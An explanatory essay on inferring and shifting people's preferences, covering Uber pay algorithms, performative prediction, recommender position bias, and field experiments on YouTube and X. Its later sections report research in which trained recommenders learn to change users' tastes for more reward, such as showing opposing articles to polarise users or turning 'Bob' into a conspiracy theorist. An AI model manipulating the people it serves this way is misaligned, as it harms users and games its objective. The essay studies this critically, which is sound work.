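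The published evidence mostly concerns how much drivers have lost. Oxera, a consultancy that analysed the data for the claimants, estimates that affected Dutch drivers have earned about €7,500 a year less since 2022 and British drivers about £5,300 a year less since 2021. Autoblog.nl's *Uber-chauffeurs zijn klaar met AI en klagen Uber aan* also gives Oxera's estimates of the real-terms fall in hourly pay, which are €7.15 for the Dutch drivers and £3.44 for the British. Even if these estimates are right, a large loss of income doesn't show that Uber predicted each driver's minimum.

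The claimants can also point to what Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors in February 2024. He said Uber could do better at targeting trips to drivers based on their preferences or "behavioural patterns", and spoke of "the right trip, at the right price, to the right driver". Uber later said he meant drivers' preferences, not individual prices, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’*.

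Uber categorically rejects the allegations, though it said it had not yet seen the claim. It says it does not adjust a trip's price based on an individual driver's behaviour or use a driver's history of acceptances and refusals to personalise pay. It says fares depend on real-time information about the trip, and that dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips.

The action is at an early stage. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million, but that case concerned automated deactivation of drivers' accounts, and Uber said it would appeal. In an April 2023 ruling closer to the dispute over pay, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had to explain which factors it uses in fare decisions and how it weighs them.

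Even if Uber's denial is true, it covers only the price of each trip. A platform could set each trip's price without regard to the driver and still send the badly paid trips to drivers who usually accept them. Those drivers' records would then consist mostly of badly paid trips because the platform sent them little else.

### Refusing work to raise the next offer

So far the driver has judged each offer on its own merits. If she believes accepting one will lower her later offers, she has a reason to refuse work she would otherwise take. Contract theorists, economists who study agreements between people with different information and interests, call this the ratchet effect. A standard example is a factory manager in a planned economy who holds back some output because the planners would respond to a good year by raising the next year's quota.

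The driver with a reservation wage of $10 is in the same position as the manager. Suppose the company offers her $13 for the first of two trips. She expects the company to offer $10 for the second trip if she accepts, and $14 if she refuses. Accepting would gain her $3 on the first trip and nothing on the second, while refusing would gain her $4 on the second, so she turns down $13 for a trip she would do for $10. A company that ignores this incentive will conclude from her refusal that even $13 is too little for her.

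The company would have to offer $14 to get her to accept the first trip. But a driver whose reservation wage really is $14 would accept that too, so the company would learn nothing from her acceptance. The experiment that earned the company an extra dollar in the earlier example works only on drivers who don't realize its purpose.

The lowest offer she accepts also depends on how likely she thinks the second trip is. If she thinks she has a 50% chance of getting it, refusing the first trip gains her $2 on average, so she accepts the first trip for $12 or more. If she plans to quit before the second trip, she has no reason to refuse a first trip that pays more than it costs her. Her lowest accepted offer therefore reflects both what the trip costs her and how long she expects to keep driving for the company.

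Fear of losing requests makes drivers too willing to accept trips, while the ratchet effect does the opposite. Both may affect the same driver, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel. If drivers believe that Uber lowers their pay when they accept trips, some may refuse trips for that reason, even if Uber is telling the truth when it denies this. There is little direct evidence on how many do.

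### When the prediction changes the data

If a company kept retraining its model on the latest responses, its estimates might eventually stop changing. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a theory of when this happens. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

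In their notation, θ stands for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when someone puts that model to use. If ℓ measures the model's error on a case Z, its performative risk is its average error on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Retraining takes the data that the current model produced and finds the settings that fit them best. A model is performatively stable if this process returns the same model:

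θ* = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is suitably smooth and curved and the data do not respond too strongly to the model. They illustrate stability with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, and the same formula can describe a driver. Let X be 1 for airport trips and −1 for all others. The company predicts that she will accept a trip with probability ½ + θX. It also displays airport trips more prominently the more it thinks she likes them, so her actual probability of accepting is:

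½ + μX + εθX

Here μ is her own leaning towards airport trips and ε is the strength of the company's influence. Let both be 0.2. Without any influence, she would accept 70% of airport trips, and a model trained on that behaviour would have θ = 0.2. Once the company uses this model, she accepts 74%. After the company retrains it, she accepts 74.8%. The process settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the company predicts that she will accept 75% of airport trips and, on average, she does. The model then overestimates what she would accept without the company's influence by 5 percentage points.

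Retraining doesn't minimise performative risk either. The model that minimises it has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. It predicts that she will accept 83% of airport trips, but she accepts only about 77%. Its average squared error is 0.183, lower than the stable model's 0.188, because it pushes her towards more lopsided choices, which are easier to predict. A company that wanted only accurate forecasts would therefore have a reason to use a model that exaggerates her tastes.

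Later research gives further reasons not to read too much into stability. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which methods for finding stable models converge on the one with the highest performative risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. Comparing forecasts with what drivers do may therefore not reveal that the forecasts influenced them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, lists methods that slow retraining to prevent large changes between rounds. These methods can help a model become stable, but the stable model may still be a poor one.

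A stable model can still be wrong about people's values, because it only has to fit the choices they make while the company is using it, whatever their reasons. The theory does not include values. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly the data respond to a model, whereas related approaches model people's utility functions.

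For example, the driver with two apps accepts once the company offers her $11.20 and refuses anything less, so retraining produces the same $11.20 estimate every time, although the trip costs her only $8. If the rival left the city, the company's estimate would start to fall again, even though neither her costs nor her tastes had changed.

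## What recommendations do to clicks and to tastes

In the airport example, the company's forecast came partly true because the company displayed airport trips more prominently. Recommender systems have this kind of effect all the time because they are built to decide what people see first. On a video site or in an online shop, the choice record is mostly clicks on items that the company's system selected and put in order. If someone's clicks on cooking videos double over a year, her click history looks the same whether she has grown fonder of cooking or the site has shown her twice as many cooking videos.

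### Equal liking, unequal clicks

People can click only on what a platform shows them, and they click more often on items near the top of a list, a tendency called position bias. Position bias distorts the record of clicks even when all the items are equally good. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) represents it by giving the item in position n a weight of n^−0.8, which roughly matches measured click rates. The first item then has a weight of 1, the second 0.57 and the tenth 0.16.

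Suppose viewers like two videos, A and B, equally, and 30% of them click on whichever one is in first place. About 17% (0.30 × 0.57) click on whichever one is in second place. The site starts by showing them in random order, so each should get about 236 clicks from the first 1,000 viewers. By luck, A gets 240 and B gets 232. The site retrains on these clicks and from then on puts A first for everyone.

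| Viewers | Order | New clicks on A | New clicks on B | A's share of all clicks so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | Random | 240 | 232 | 51% |
| Second 1,000 | A first | 300 | 172 | 57% |
| Third 1,000 | A first | 300 | 172 | 59% |

A's share keeps rising towards 64%, the share it gets whenever it is on top. No viewer's taste has changed, and the eight-click lead that started the rise was due to chance. With β set to 1, a logit learner that ignored position would infer from 300 clicks against 172 that the values differ by ln(300/172) ≈ 0.56, when the true difference is zero. Position distorts this estimate in the same way that the unrecorded bonus distorted the estimate of the driver's values.

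On a longer list, the gap can grow much wider. If the site moves B down to tenth place, only about 5% of viewers click on it, and A looks six times as popular. If B drops off the page, it gets no clicks, and the site stops collecting the data that could correct the ranking.

### Simulated users whose tastes never change

Chaney and colleagues simulated how repeatedly retraining a recommender affects a community of users. Each of the 100 users had a fixed value for every item and knew nearly all of that value in advance. In each round, ten new items arrived, and every user multiplied each item's known value by a weight for its position and picked the item with the highest result. One recommender ranked items by popularity, and another used matrix factorisation, which predicts a person's choices from patterns in everyone's choices. For comparison, they also ran a recommender that ordered items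 at random and an ideal one that had access to the users' true values.

To measure how alike people's choices became, they paired each user with the one the system treated as most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen, then compared the result with that for the same pair under ideal recommendations. When they trained the recommenders only once, choices became slightly more similar than the ideal and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained in every round, every recommender except the random one made choices more similar than the ideal, and the excess grew with further rounds without a matching gain in value to users. The users who got the least value from the platform generally had the most excess similarity.

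Anyone who saw only these choices would conclude that the users' tastes were converging, although Chaney and colleagues had fixed those tastes at the start. The simulation can't show how strong this effect is on a real site, where people get bored and change their minds.

Engineers often test a recommender by setting aside some past clicks and checking how well it predicts them. This test would not expose the problem because, as Chaney and colleagues point out, it favours systems similar to the one that was running when people clicked. In the example above, a model that ranks A over B will pass the test as long as A stays on top.

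### Clicks that would have happened anyway

A recommender does not cause every click on its recommendations. Someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves may click on a hat listed under "Customers who bought this also bought", but she might have searched for a hat without the link. Sharma, Hofman and Watts call this a convenience click in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015). To estimate how common such clicks were, they used nine months of browsing data that 2.1 million people had agreed to share through the Bing Toolbar, a browser add-on.

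Amazon could have answered the question by removing recommendations for some customers at random. Sharma and colleagues had no such experiment, so they looked for days when traffic to a single product jumped to at least five times its usual level. Suppose a page for gloves normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of those visitors click through to a recommended hat. Then a television programme mentions the gloves, and the page gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks through to the hat. The extra 1,000 visits brought 30 extra clicks, or 3%. At that rate, the recommendation accounts for only 3 of the usual 12 clicks, and the other 9 people would probably have found the hat anyway.

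This calculation works only if interest in the hat itself did not rise on the same day. When the writer George Saunders appeared on *The Colbert Report* to promote *Tenth of December*, some viewers may also have become curious about his older books and would have looked them up even without Amazon's recommendations. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept only the jumps during which direct visits to the recommended products, such as those from searches, stayed fairly constant. More than 4,000 jumps met this condition.

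Sharma and colleagues estimated that recommendations drew about 3% of the extra visitors and caused at most a quarter of the recommendation clicks on these products. The rest would probably have happened anyway. Recommendation links brought in about 30% of all product views in the data, so if recommendations caused the same fraction of these clicks across the site, they would have caused roughly 8% of views. That is close to the result of a randomised experiment the paper cites, in which recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9% on a Latin American shopping site.

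The sample leaned towards popular products and e-books, and Amazon did not personalise this type of recommendation. The figure may also be a poor guide to video feeds, because many people open a feed with nothing particular in mind and would presumably never have searched for most of the clips they watch.

The convenience clicks are comparatively good evidence for a value learner, because those customers already wanted the product and the recommendation only made it easier to find. The other clicks can be informative too, since a customer may love a hat she would never have found by herself, but which hats she discovers depends on which ones Amazon shows next to the gloves.

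### A sleep reminder that raised late-night viewing

A randomised experiment on a large short-video platform suggests that a change in behaviour can outlast the recommendation that set it off even if the person's taste hasn't changed (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*). The platform wanted people to spend less time watching late at night, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it boosted the ranking of short videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to get some rest.

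Users who got the boosted reminders increased their late-night viewing by 14.75% and their overall viewing by 2.18% during the campaign week, compared with users who did not get the boost. Their viewing stayed higher for several weeks after the platform removed the boost.

Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. It therefore rarely showed them any and collected little data that could correct the estimate, as with video B once it had dropped off the page. The campaign showed these users celebrity content, they watched it, and the retrained recommender kept recommending related videos. In this account, the campaign improved the platform's estimate of what the users would watch without changing their tastes.

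This explanation fits the changes in what the feed contained and the differences between users who had seen more or less celebrity content before. But some users may also have acquired a taste for celebrity videos by watching them. To separate these explanations, the platform could have kept the campaign data out of retraining for a random half of the users who got the reminders. If that half's viewing had stayed as high as the other half's, the retrained recommender could not have been the reason. Viewing time also would not reveal whether someone watching celebrities at three in the morning wished she were asleep.

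### Ratings that move towards the prediction

Clicks depend on both what people like and what they are shown, so some researchers have asked people to rate things while controlling which predicted rating they saw. Cosley, Lam and colleagues ran an early test in *Is seeing believing?* (2003), in which people rated films they had rated before. People who saw no prediction mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When the system displayed a prediction, their ratings tended to move towards it, whether or not it was accurate. People could also tell when a system was manipulating its predictions.

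Forgetting could explain some of this, since a person who saw a film two years ago may rely on the displayed rating to fill in what she has forgotten. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, reduced that problem by asking people to rate television programmes immediately after watching them. Across three laboratory experiments, viewers' ratings still moved towards the system's rating. The effect was linear, so doubling the change to the displayed rating roughly doubled the change in the viewer's. It also depended on how reliable viewers thought the system was, which suggests that the displayed rating did not influence them merely by being on the screen.

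Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the system's rating anchors a preference that the viewer constructs when asked. That is a stronger claim than saying the rating changed her answer. She may have enjoyed the programme as much as she would have otherwise, but been unsure whether that much enjoyment meant three stars or four, and used the prediction from a reliable system as a reasonable guide to how other people use the scale. Or she may have had no settled opinion until the researchers asked for one. Either way, a rating given right after the programme can't show whether the change lasts. A better test would be whether she chooses to watch the next episode a week later, with no rating on display.

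There is some evidence that recommendations influence economic behaviour as well as ratings, from earlier research cited by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*. But a customer might pay more for a highly rated product because she trusts the system's judgement of its quality, which would mean that her beliefs had changed rather than her tastes. *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, was designed to draw a related distinction between the effect of noticing a film and the effect of expecting it to be good. It randomised which films were recommended to each user and asked users what they expected of films they had not seen.

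Anchoring also makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose viewers would give a programme 3 stars on average, the system predicts 4, and their ratings move a quarter of the way towards the prediction. The average rating is then 3.25, so the prediction seems to be off by 0.75 stars instead of 1. But if the system retrains on these ratings, it next predicts 3.25, new viewers give 3.06, and the error soon disappears. Position bias, by contrast, kept adding to A's lead. To keep ratings high, a company would have to keep inflating its predictions, and the users in Cosley and colleagues' study noticed that kind of manipulation.

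### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Star ratings for television programmes are easy to change, but many people worry more about influence on political views. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations can make political views more extreme. They built a site that resembled YouTube, filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants.

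In three of the experiments, each participant began with an assigned video and repeatedly chose what to watch next from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the four were evenly split. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people a sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, to test the idea that YouTube leads viewers down a "rabbit hole".

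The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed on the site, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The method could detect such effects, because the first video did influence the attitudes of participants with moderate views.

The difference between the two sets of recommendations was small, though. Someone choosing at random from the slanted lists would watch only about half a video more from her starting side than someone doing the same with the balanced lists, because a single click on an opposing video reverses the slant of the next list. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from longer exposure or on small groups of susceptible people, and that earlier versions of YouTube's recommender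 may have been more harmful.

They also cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news. That experiment did not detect a change in attitudes either.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The strongest evidence that a real feed can change opinions comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed, which selects and ranks posts, and a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they follow. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks that summer. The company was not involved, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

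About three-quarters of the participants already used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The experiment tested the effect of switching the algorithm off for these users and on for the rest. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with similar users who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
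| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effect on any of the outcomes at the 5% level. Switching it on affected everything in the table except partisanship and hostility between parties. It shifted a combined index of all the questions about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

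Gauthier and colleagues also compared the first 100 posts that participants would see on each feed. On the algorithmic feed, conservative posts were about 20% more common, posts from political activists were about 27% more common, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

These differences in exposure help explain the asymmetry. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, and the chronological feed also shows posts from accounts a user follows. In a smaller sample, the researchers checked what the switchers' chronological feeds would have contained by the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher than for people who had never switched, a relative increase of 60%. Switching the algorithm off did not noticeably change which accounts long-standing users followed.

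On X, the accounts people followed partly reflected what the algorithm had shown them earlier. So a value learner can pick up the algorithm's influence even from follows, which might seem like better evidence than clicks because people choose each account themselves and no ranking determines which of its posts they see.

The experiment did not follow people who switched the algorithm on and later switched it off again, so it can't show directly that the change in their opinions lasts. Its two groups also differed from the start, since the people on the chronological feed had chosen it and were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. The results may also be specific to X in 2023, since platforms can change their algorithms.

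These findings are still consistent with an earlier null result. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. This changed the political content they saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation. If people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm, we would expect no detectable effect from switching it off. In 2025, another team used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in X's feed, which changed how people felt about the opposing party. This shows that a ranking can affect those feelings, but the experiment tested a ranking the researchers had designed rather than X's own.

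### How strong the evidence is for changed wants

Randomised experiments on working platforms have repeatedly found that recommenders change what people see and do. The evidence that they change what people want is much weaker. The closest is the shift in policy priorities on X, which concerns what people think a government should deal with first. But a user who sees more posts about crime may come to believe that crime has risen, and then rank it higher even though she cares about safety no more than before. Views on the war in Ukraine also combine beliefs about what is happening with judgements about what matters.

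The null results don't settle the question either. The YouTube sessions lasted less than half an hour on average, which is little time to change an opinion about gun control. On X, most people whose algorithmic feed was switched off had been using it before the experiment. Their opinions would stay the same if the algorithm had never influenced them, but also if it had influenced them long ago and the effect had become permanent. Without a record of their opinions from before they first used it, we can't tell which.

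Most of the field evidence is also about politics, where party loyalty is slow to change. Tastes in music or cooking videos may be easier to influence, and a company that recommends videos has more reason to try. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) point out in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* that many recommender algorithms assume tastes are fixed, and they model what happens if tastes drift towards the recommendations. How fast real people's tastes drift, if they do, remains largely unmeasured.

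To measure a change in taste, a video site could recommend more cooking videos to a random group of new users for several months. It would then give all the new users the same list of videos to choose from, in random order and without ratings or predictions, and ask what they expected of each one. After showing both groups the same recommendations for a few months, it would repeat the test. If the first group still picked more cooking videos than the other group, but didn't expect more of them, a change in taste would be the most likely explanation, because neither current exposure nor stated expectations would account for the difference.

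## Why systems trained on engagement can shift preferences

Researchers have barely measured how much recommendations change what real people want, but there is a theoretical reason to expect some systems to change preferences. A recommender gets engagement by showing people what they like. If its training also rewards later clicks, it can sometimes get more engagement by first changing what people like.

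Suppose a viewer clicks on 40% of the gardening videos that a site recommends to her and only 10% of the true-crime videos. Suppose also that three true-crime recommendations are enough to give her a taste for the genre, after which she clicks on 70% of the true-crime videos she is recommended. If the site recommends ten gardening videos, one at a time, she will click on 4 on average. If it recommends ten true-crime videos instead, she will click on an average of 0.3 of the first three and 4.9 of the other seven, or 5.2 in all.

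A system trained to get the next click will recommend gardening, while one trained to maximise clicks over all ten videos will recommend true crime. The two choices do equally well over six videos, so a system trained to maximise clicks over any longer span can get more of them by changing her taste.

A system can create more true-crime fans without anyone at the company wanting it to. The usual way to train a system on later rewards is reinforcement learning, which tries out different recommendations and then favours those that led to higher total rewards. Some viewers happen to get several true-crime videos early on and click more later, so training makes the system show several of these videos early on more often. The algorithm needs only a record of what it showed and what people clicked, not an explicit estimate of their tastes.

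As with the driver who came to enjoy evening work, a value learner couldn't tell from the viewer's recent clicks that the site had changed her taste. She may also be glad of the new interest, so we can't judge from the extra clicks alone whether the site did her a disservice.

### Changing the users instead of the predictions

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. In the theory of performative prediction, the second possibility gave a company a reason to exaggerate a driver's taste for airport trips. Krueger and colleagues call any change that an algorithm causes in its own data "auto-induced distributional shift".

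An incentive can exist without affecting what a system learns. Ordinary training scores each prediction separately, so the system gets no credit for making next week's users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when it has no effect on learning. They worry that engineers who change how a system trains may accidentally reveal the incentive, so that it starts to affect what the system learns, even if the scoring stays the same.

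They tested this with a learner that had to predict two random numbers. Both numbers averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number made the other less variable in the next round, and therefore easier to predict. Ordinary learners almost never took advantage of this. They then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often gave up accuracy on one number to make the other easier to predict. Learners that did this had better results at the next comparison, so the procedure tended to copy them.

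In a news site simulated by Krueger and colleagues, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. They had built some drift into the simulation by making the top article always increase interest in its topic, so their finding concerns only the extra drift. The extra drift appeared only among learners that were already more than 60% accurate. They also rotated the learners among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the number-guessing test but not on the news site.

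Reinforcement learning normally exposes a system to the incentive to shift people's preferences, because it is designed to take later rewards into account. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a causal diagram to trace the problem. A recommendation can lead directly to a click, or it can alter the user's interests and so lead to more clicks later. Engineers want the system to find things people already like, but clicks from altered interests count just as much towards its reward.

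Kasirzadeh and Evans call this problem user tampering. To decide whether a system exploits its influence on users, they imagine training the same system in a world where recommendations don't affect what users like. If the two versions would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real one is exploiting its influence.

Kasirzadeh and Evans demonstrated this with simulated users who each received 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They based this effect on studies in which people who saw opposing views on social media became more partisan.

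With left-wing users, the trained system spent about the first quarter of the session inferring their leanings. For the next quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and for the second half it switched to left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user's preferences did not respond to this treatment, and the system recommended what that user already liked.

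Tampering gained the system little. A simple rule achieved similar totals by recommending ten articles at random and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Yet when Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training, it kept leading to tampering. They had built the polarising effect into the users, so the experiment shows that a standard algorithm can find such an effect when it exists, but not how easily real readers polarise.

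One possible remedy is to estimate a user's preferences once and then reward the recommender for matching that estimate, whatever she later clicks on. The recommender would then get no extra reward for changing her preferences. But if she became interested in politics on her own, it would keep serving her old tastes. To avoid this, its designers would need to know which changes would have happened without the recommender's influence.

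### Estimating what a recommender will do to its users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to estimate, before a company deploys a new recommender, how it would shift users' preferences. They treat a user's preferences as part of a hidden state that may change after every recommendation. The recommender has data only on the lists it showed and the items the user picked from them.

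The link between preferences and picks is a version of the logit model:

P(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(β·v(x))

Here v(x) is how well an item of type x matches the user's current preferences, and p(x) is that type's share of the list. The formula accounts for exposure, since people can pick a type more often simply because the list contains more of it.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the value learner knows this choice model. They train a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from her history, so that the choice model, given those estimates, assigns a high probability to her actual next choice. They argue that without such an assumption, it would be too hard to work out both what people prefer and how their preferences change.

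The network learned from 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. On another 2,500 histories kept back for testing, it estimated preferences almost as well as an ideal observer that knew exactly how the simulated users' preferences changed. It also did well with a somewhat inaccurate choice model.

The trained network can then simulate a recommender that no user has encountered. The network estimates a user's preferences, the new recommender produces a list, and the choice model predicts which item the user would pick. That pick joins the user's history, and the process repeats. After many runs, the company has an estimate of how the recommender would shift people's preferences.

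People's tastes also change without a recommender, so the company needs a comparison to judge that estimate. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare it with how preferences develop in someone who can consider everything available rather than only a short list. No one can collect such data, so they substitute a recommender that picks items at random and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".

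A random feed can still influence people's preferences. If a third of a site's catalogue is true crime, a random recommender will show a lot of true crime, and any taste for it that people acquire as a result will count as natural. Comparing against a random feed therefore removes the influence of the ranking but not the influence of whoever chose the catalogue.

The penalised objective adds three equally weighted scores for each item a user picks. The scores measure the item's value by her preferences at the time, by her initial preferences, and by the preferences she would have had with random recommendations. A recommender that gets people to pick things they would otherwise have disliked gains on the first score but loses on the other two.

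Carroll and colleagues set up their simulation so that a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users' preferences. They represented each user's preferences as an angle, with everyone starting near 130 degrees. The consistency of users' choices, β, depended on this angle, with a peak at 80 degrees and a much higher one at 270. A recommender can get more engagement from users who choose consistently, so it had an incentive to move them towards one of these peaks. Users also tended to adopt whatever preferences they expected the recommender to satisfy.

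The table gives the average total over a simulated user's history. Short-horizon recommenders maximise the value of the next pick, and long-horizon ones maximise the total.

| Recommender | Engagement, by preferences at the time | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
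| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, long-horizon training raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49, but the value of people's picks, judged by their initial preferences, fell from 1.99 to roughly zero (−0.08). The recommender had pushed their preferences into one narrow region. Under random recommendations, preferences were more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

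The penalised long-horizon recommender scored 5.28 on engagement and 6.21 by initial preferences. Its advantage by initial and natural preferences is unsurprising because it was trained on both. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it was almost 30% of the unpenalised version's score, and a company that earns money from engagement may disagree.

These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and a real company could do the same only by experimenting on its customers. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the long-horizon training with the neural network in place of the simulated users, then tested the resulting recommenders on the simulated users. The penalised recommender scored 5.48 on engagement and 5.61 when judged by the users' initial preferences. Without the penalty, the scores were 6.40 and −1.24.

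The network was less reliable at judging how bad the unpenalised recommender was. Measured by people's natural preferences, the true value of their picks was −1.83, but the network estimated it at 1.48. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly overall. But a company that used the network to check a single recommender could have wrongly concluded that people were getting things they would naturally have liked.

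### Bob and the conspiracy videos

The penalty assumes that a person's initial or natural preferences deserve protection. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. They extend the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a system that acts step by step to earn reward. Their Dynamic Reward MDP replaces the usual fixed reward function with several, and the system's actions can affect which one the person has at each step.

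They write θ for the person's state of mind, which includes her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences, and R_θ for the corresponding reward function. In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes them, so he values the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at +100. If the system stops showing them to him, he returns to his original state of mind.

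Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's reactions as he has them:

U = R_θ₀ + R_θ₁ + R_θ₂ + …

Each term is the value Bob places on one step, given his state of mind at that step. If doing nothing is worth 0, one exposure gives a total of −100, two give 0, three give +100 and ten give +800. A system that plans for three steps or more will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward. They argue that it is close to what a recommender maximises when it trains on cumulative clicks, because each click reflects what the user likes at that moment.

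Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can change our judgement even when the mathematics stays the same, so we may not be able to tell from the reward functions alone which influence is acceptable. With the conspiracy videos, it seems obvious that the system has wronged Bob. Suppose we replace the videos with early-morning runs. Bob hates the first run, comes to love the rest, and would lapse if his running app stopped prompting him. The numbers are the same, but many people would now say the app did him a favour.

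They call a case like Bob's normatively ambiguous, because no single policy is best under every reward function he could have. By his original preferences, the system should never show him conspiracy theories, but once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he thinks it should always show them, even if he later changes his mind.

### Looking less far ahead

The gardening example suggests an easy remedy, which is to train systems only on the next click. This prevents some kinds of influence. A system that plans one step ahead can't learn a strategy that takes three steps, and its training doesn't reward giving up clicks now to get more later.

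Carroll and colleagues prove a result about the opposite case, where a system looks far ahead. The result covers simple situations in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the original one after it changes. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change once its horizon is long enough. In the viewer example, those averages are 0.7 and 0.4 clicks per video, and the horizon must be longer than six videos.

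But a short horizon can also hide the harms of influence. Clickbait gets clicks at first but makes people trust the site less over time. A system trained only on the next click will keep recommending it, while one also trained on later clicks can learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this problem was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

A recommender can also change tastes without gaining anything from it. In Lankireddy and colleagues' model of drifting tastes, an algorithm that assumes fixed tastes can still, under some conditions, learn to estimate accurately what the population likes. But the more it sticks to items that already seem to work, instead of trying others, the more it can polarise people's tastes, so its estimate may be accurate about tastes that the algorithm helped to create.

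The 2022 simulation gave a similar result. The short-horizon recommender moved users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, only less far.

### Eight answers to whose preferences count

If changing the horizon isn't enough, designers have to decide which of a person's preferences a system should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious problem with each.

| Objective | What counts | Main problem |
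|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | The system can gain by making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Her preferences at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Her preferences at the start | The system can entrench them, or leave her unhappy later |
| Natural shifts reward | The preferences she would have had without the system | The system can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
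| Constrained real-time reward | Her preferences at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | The system may have to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Her current preferences, for the next step only | The system may still use clickbait, and it is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and may choose badly |
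| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences she could come to have | Often only inaction is acceptable to all of them |

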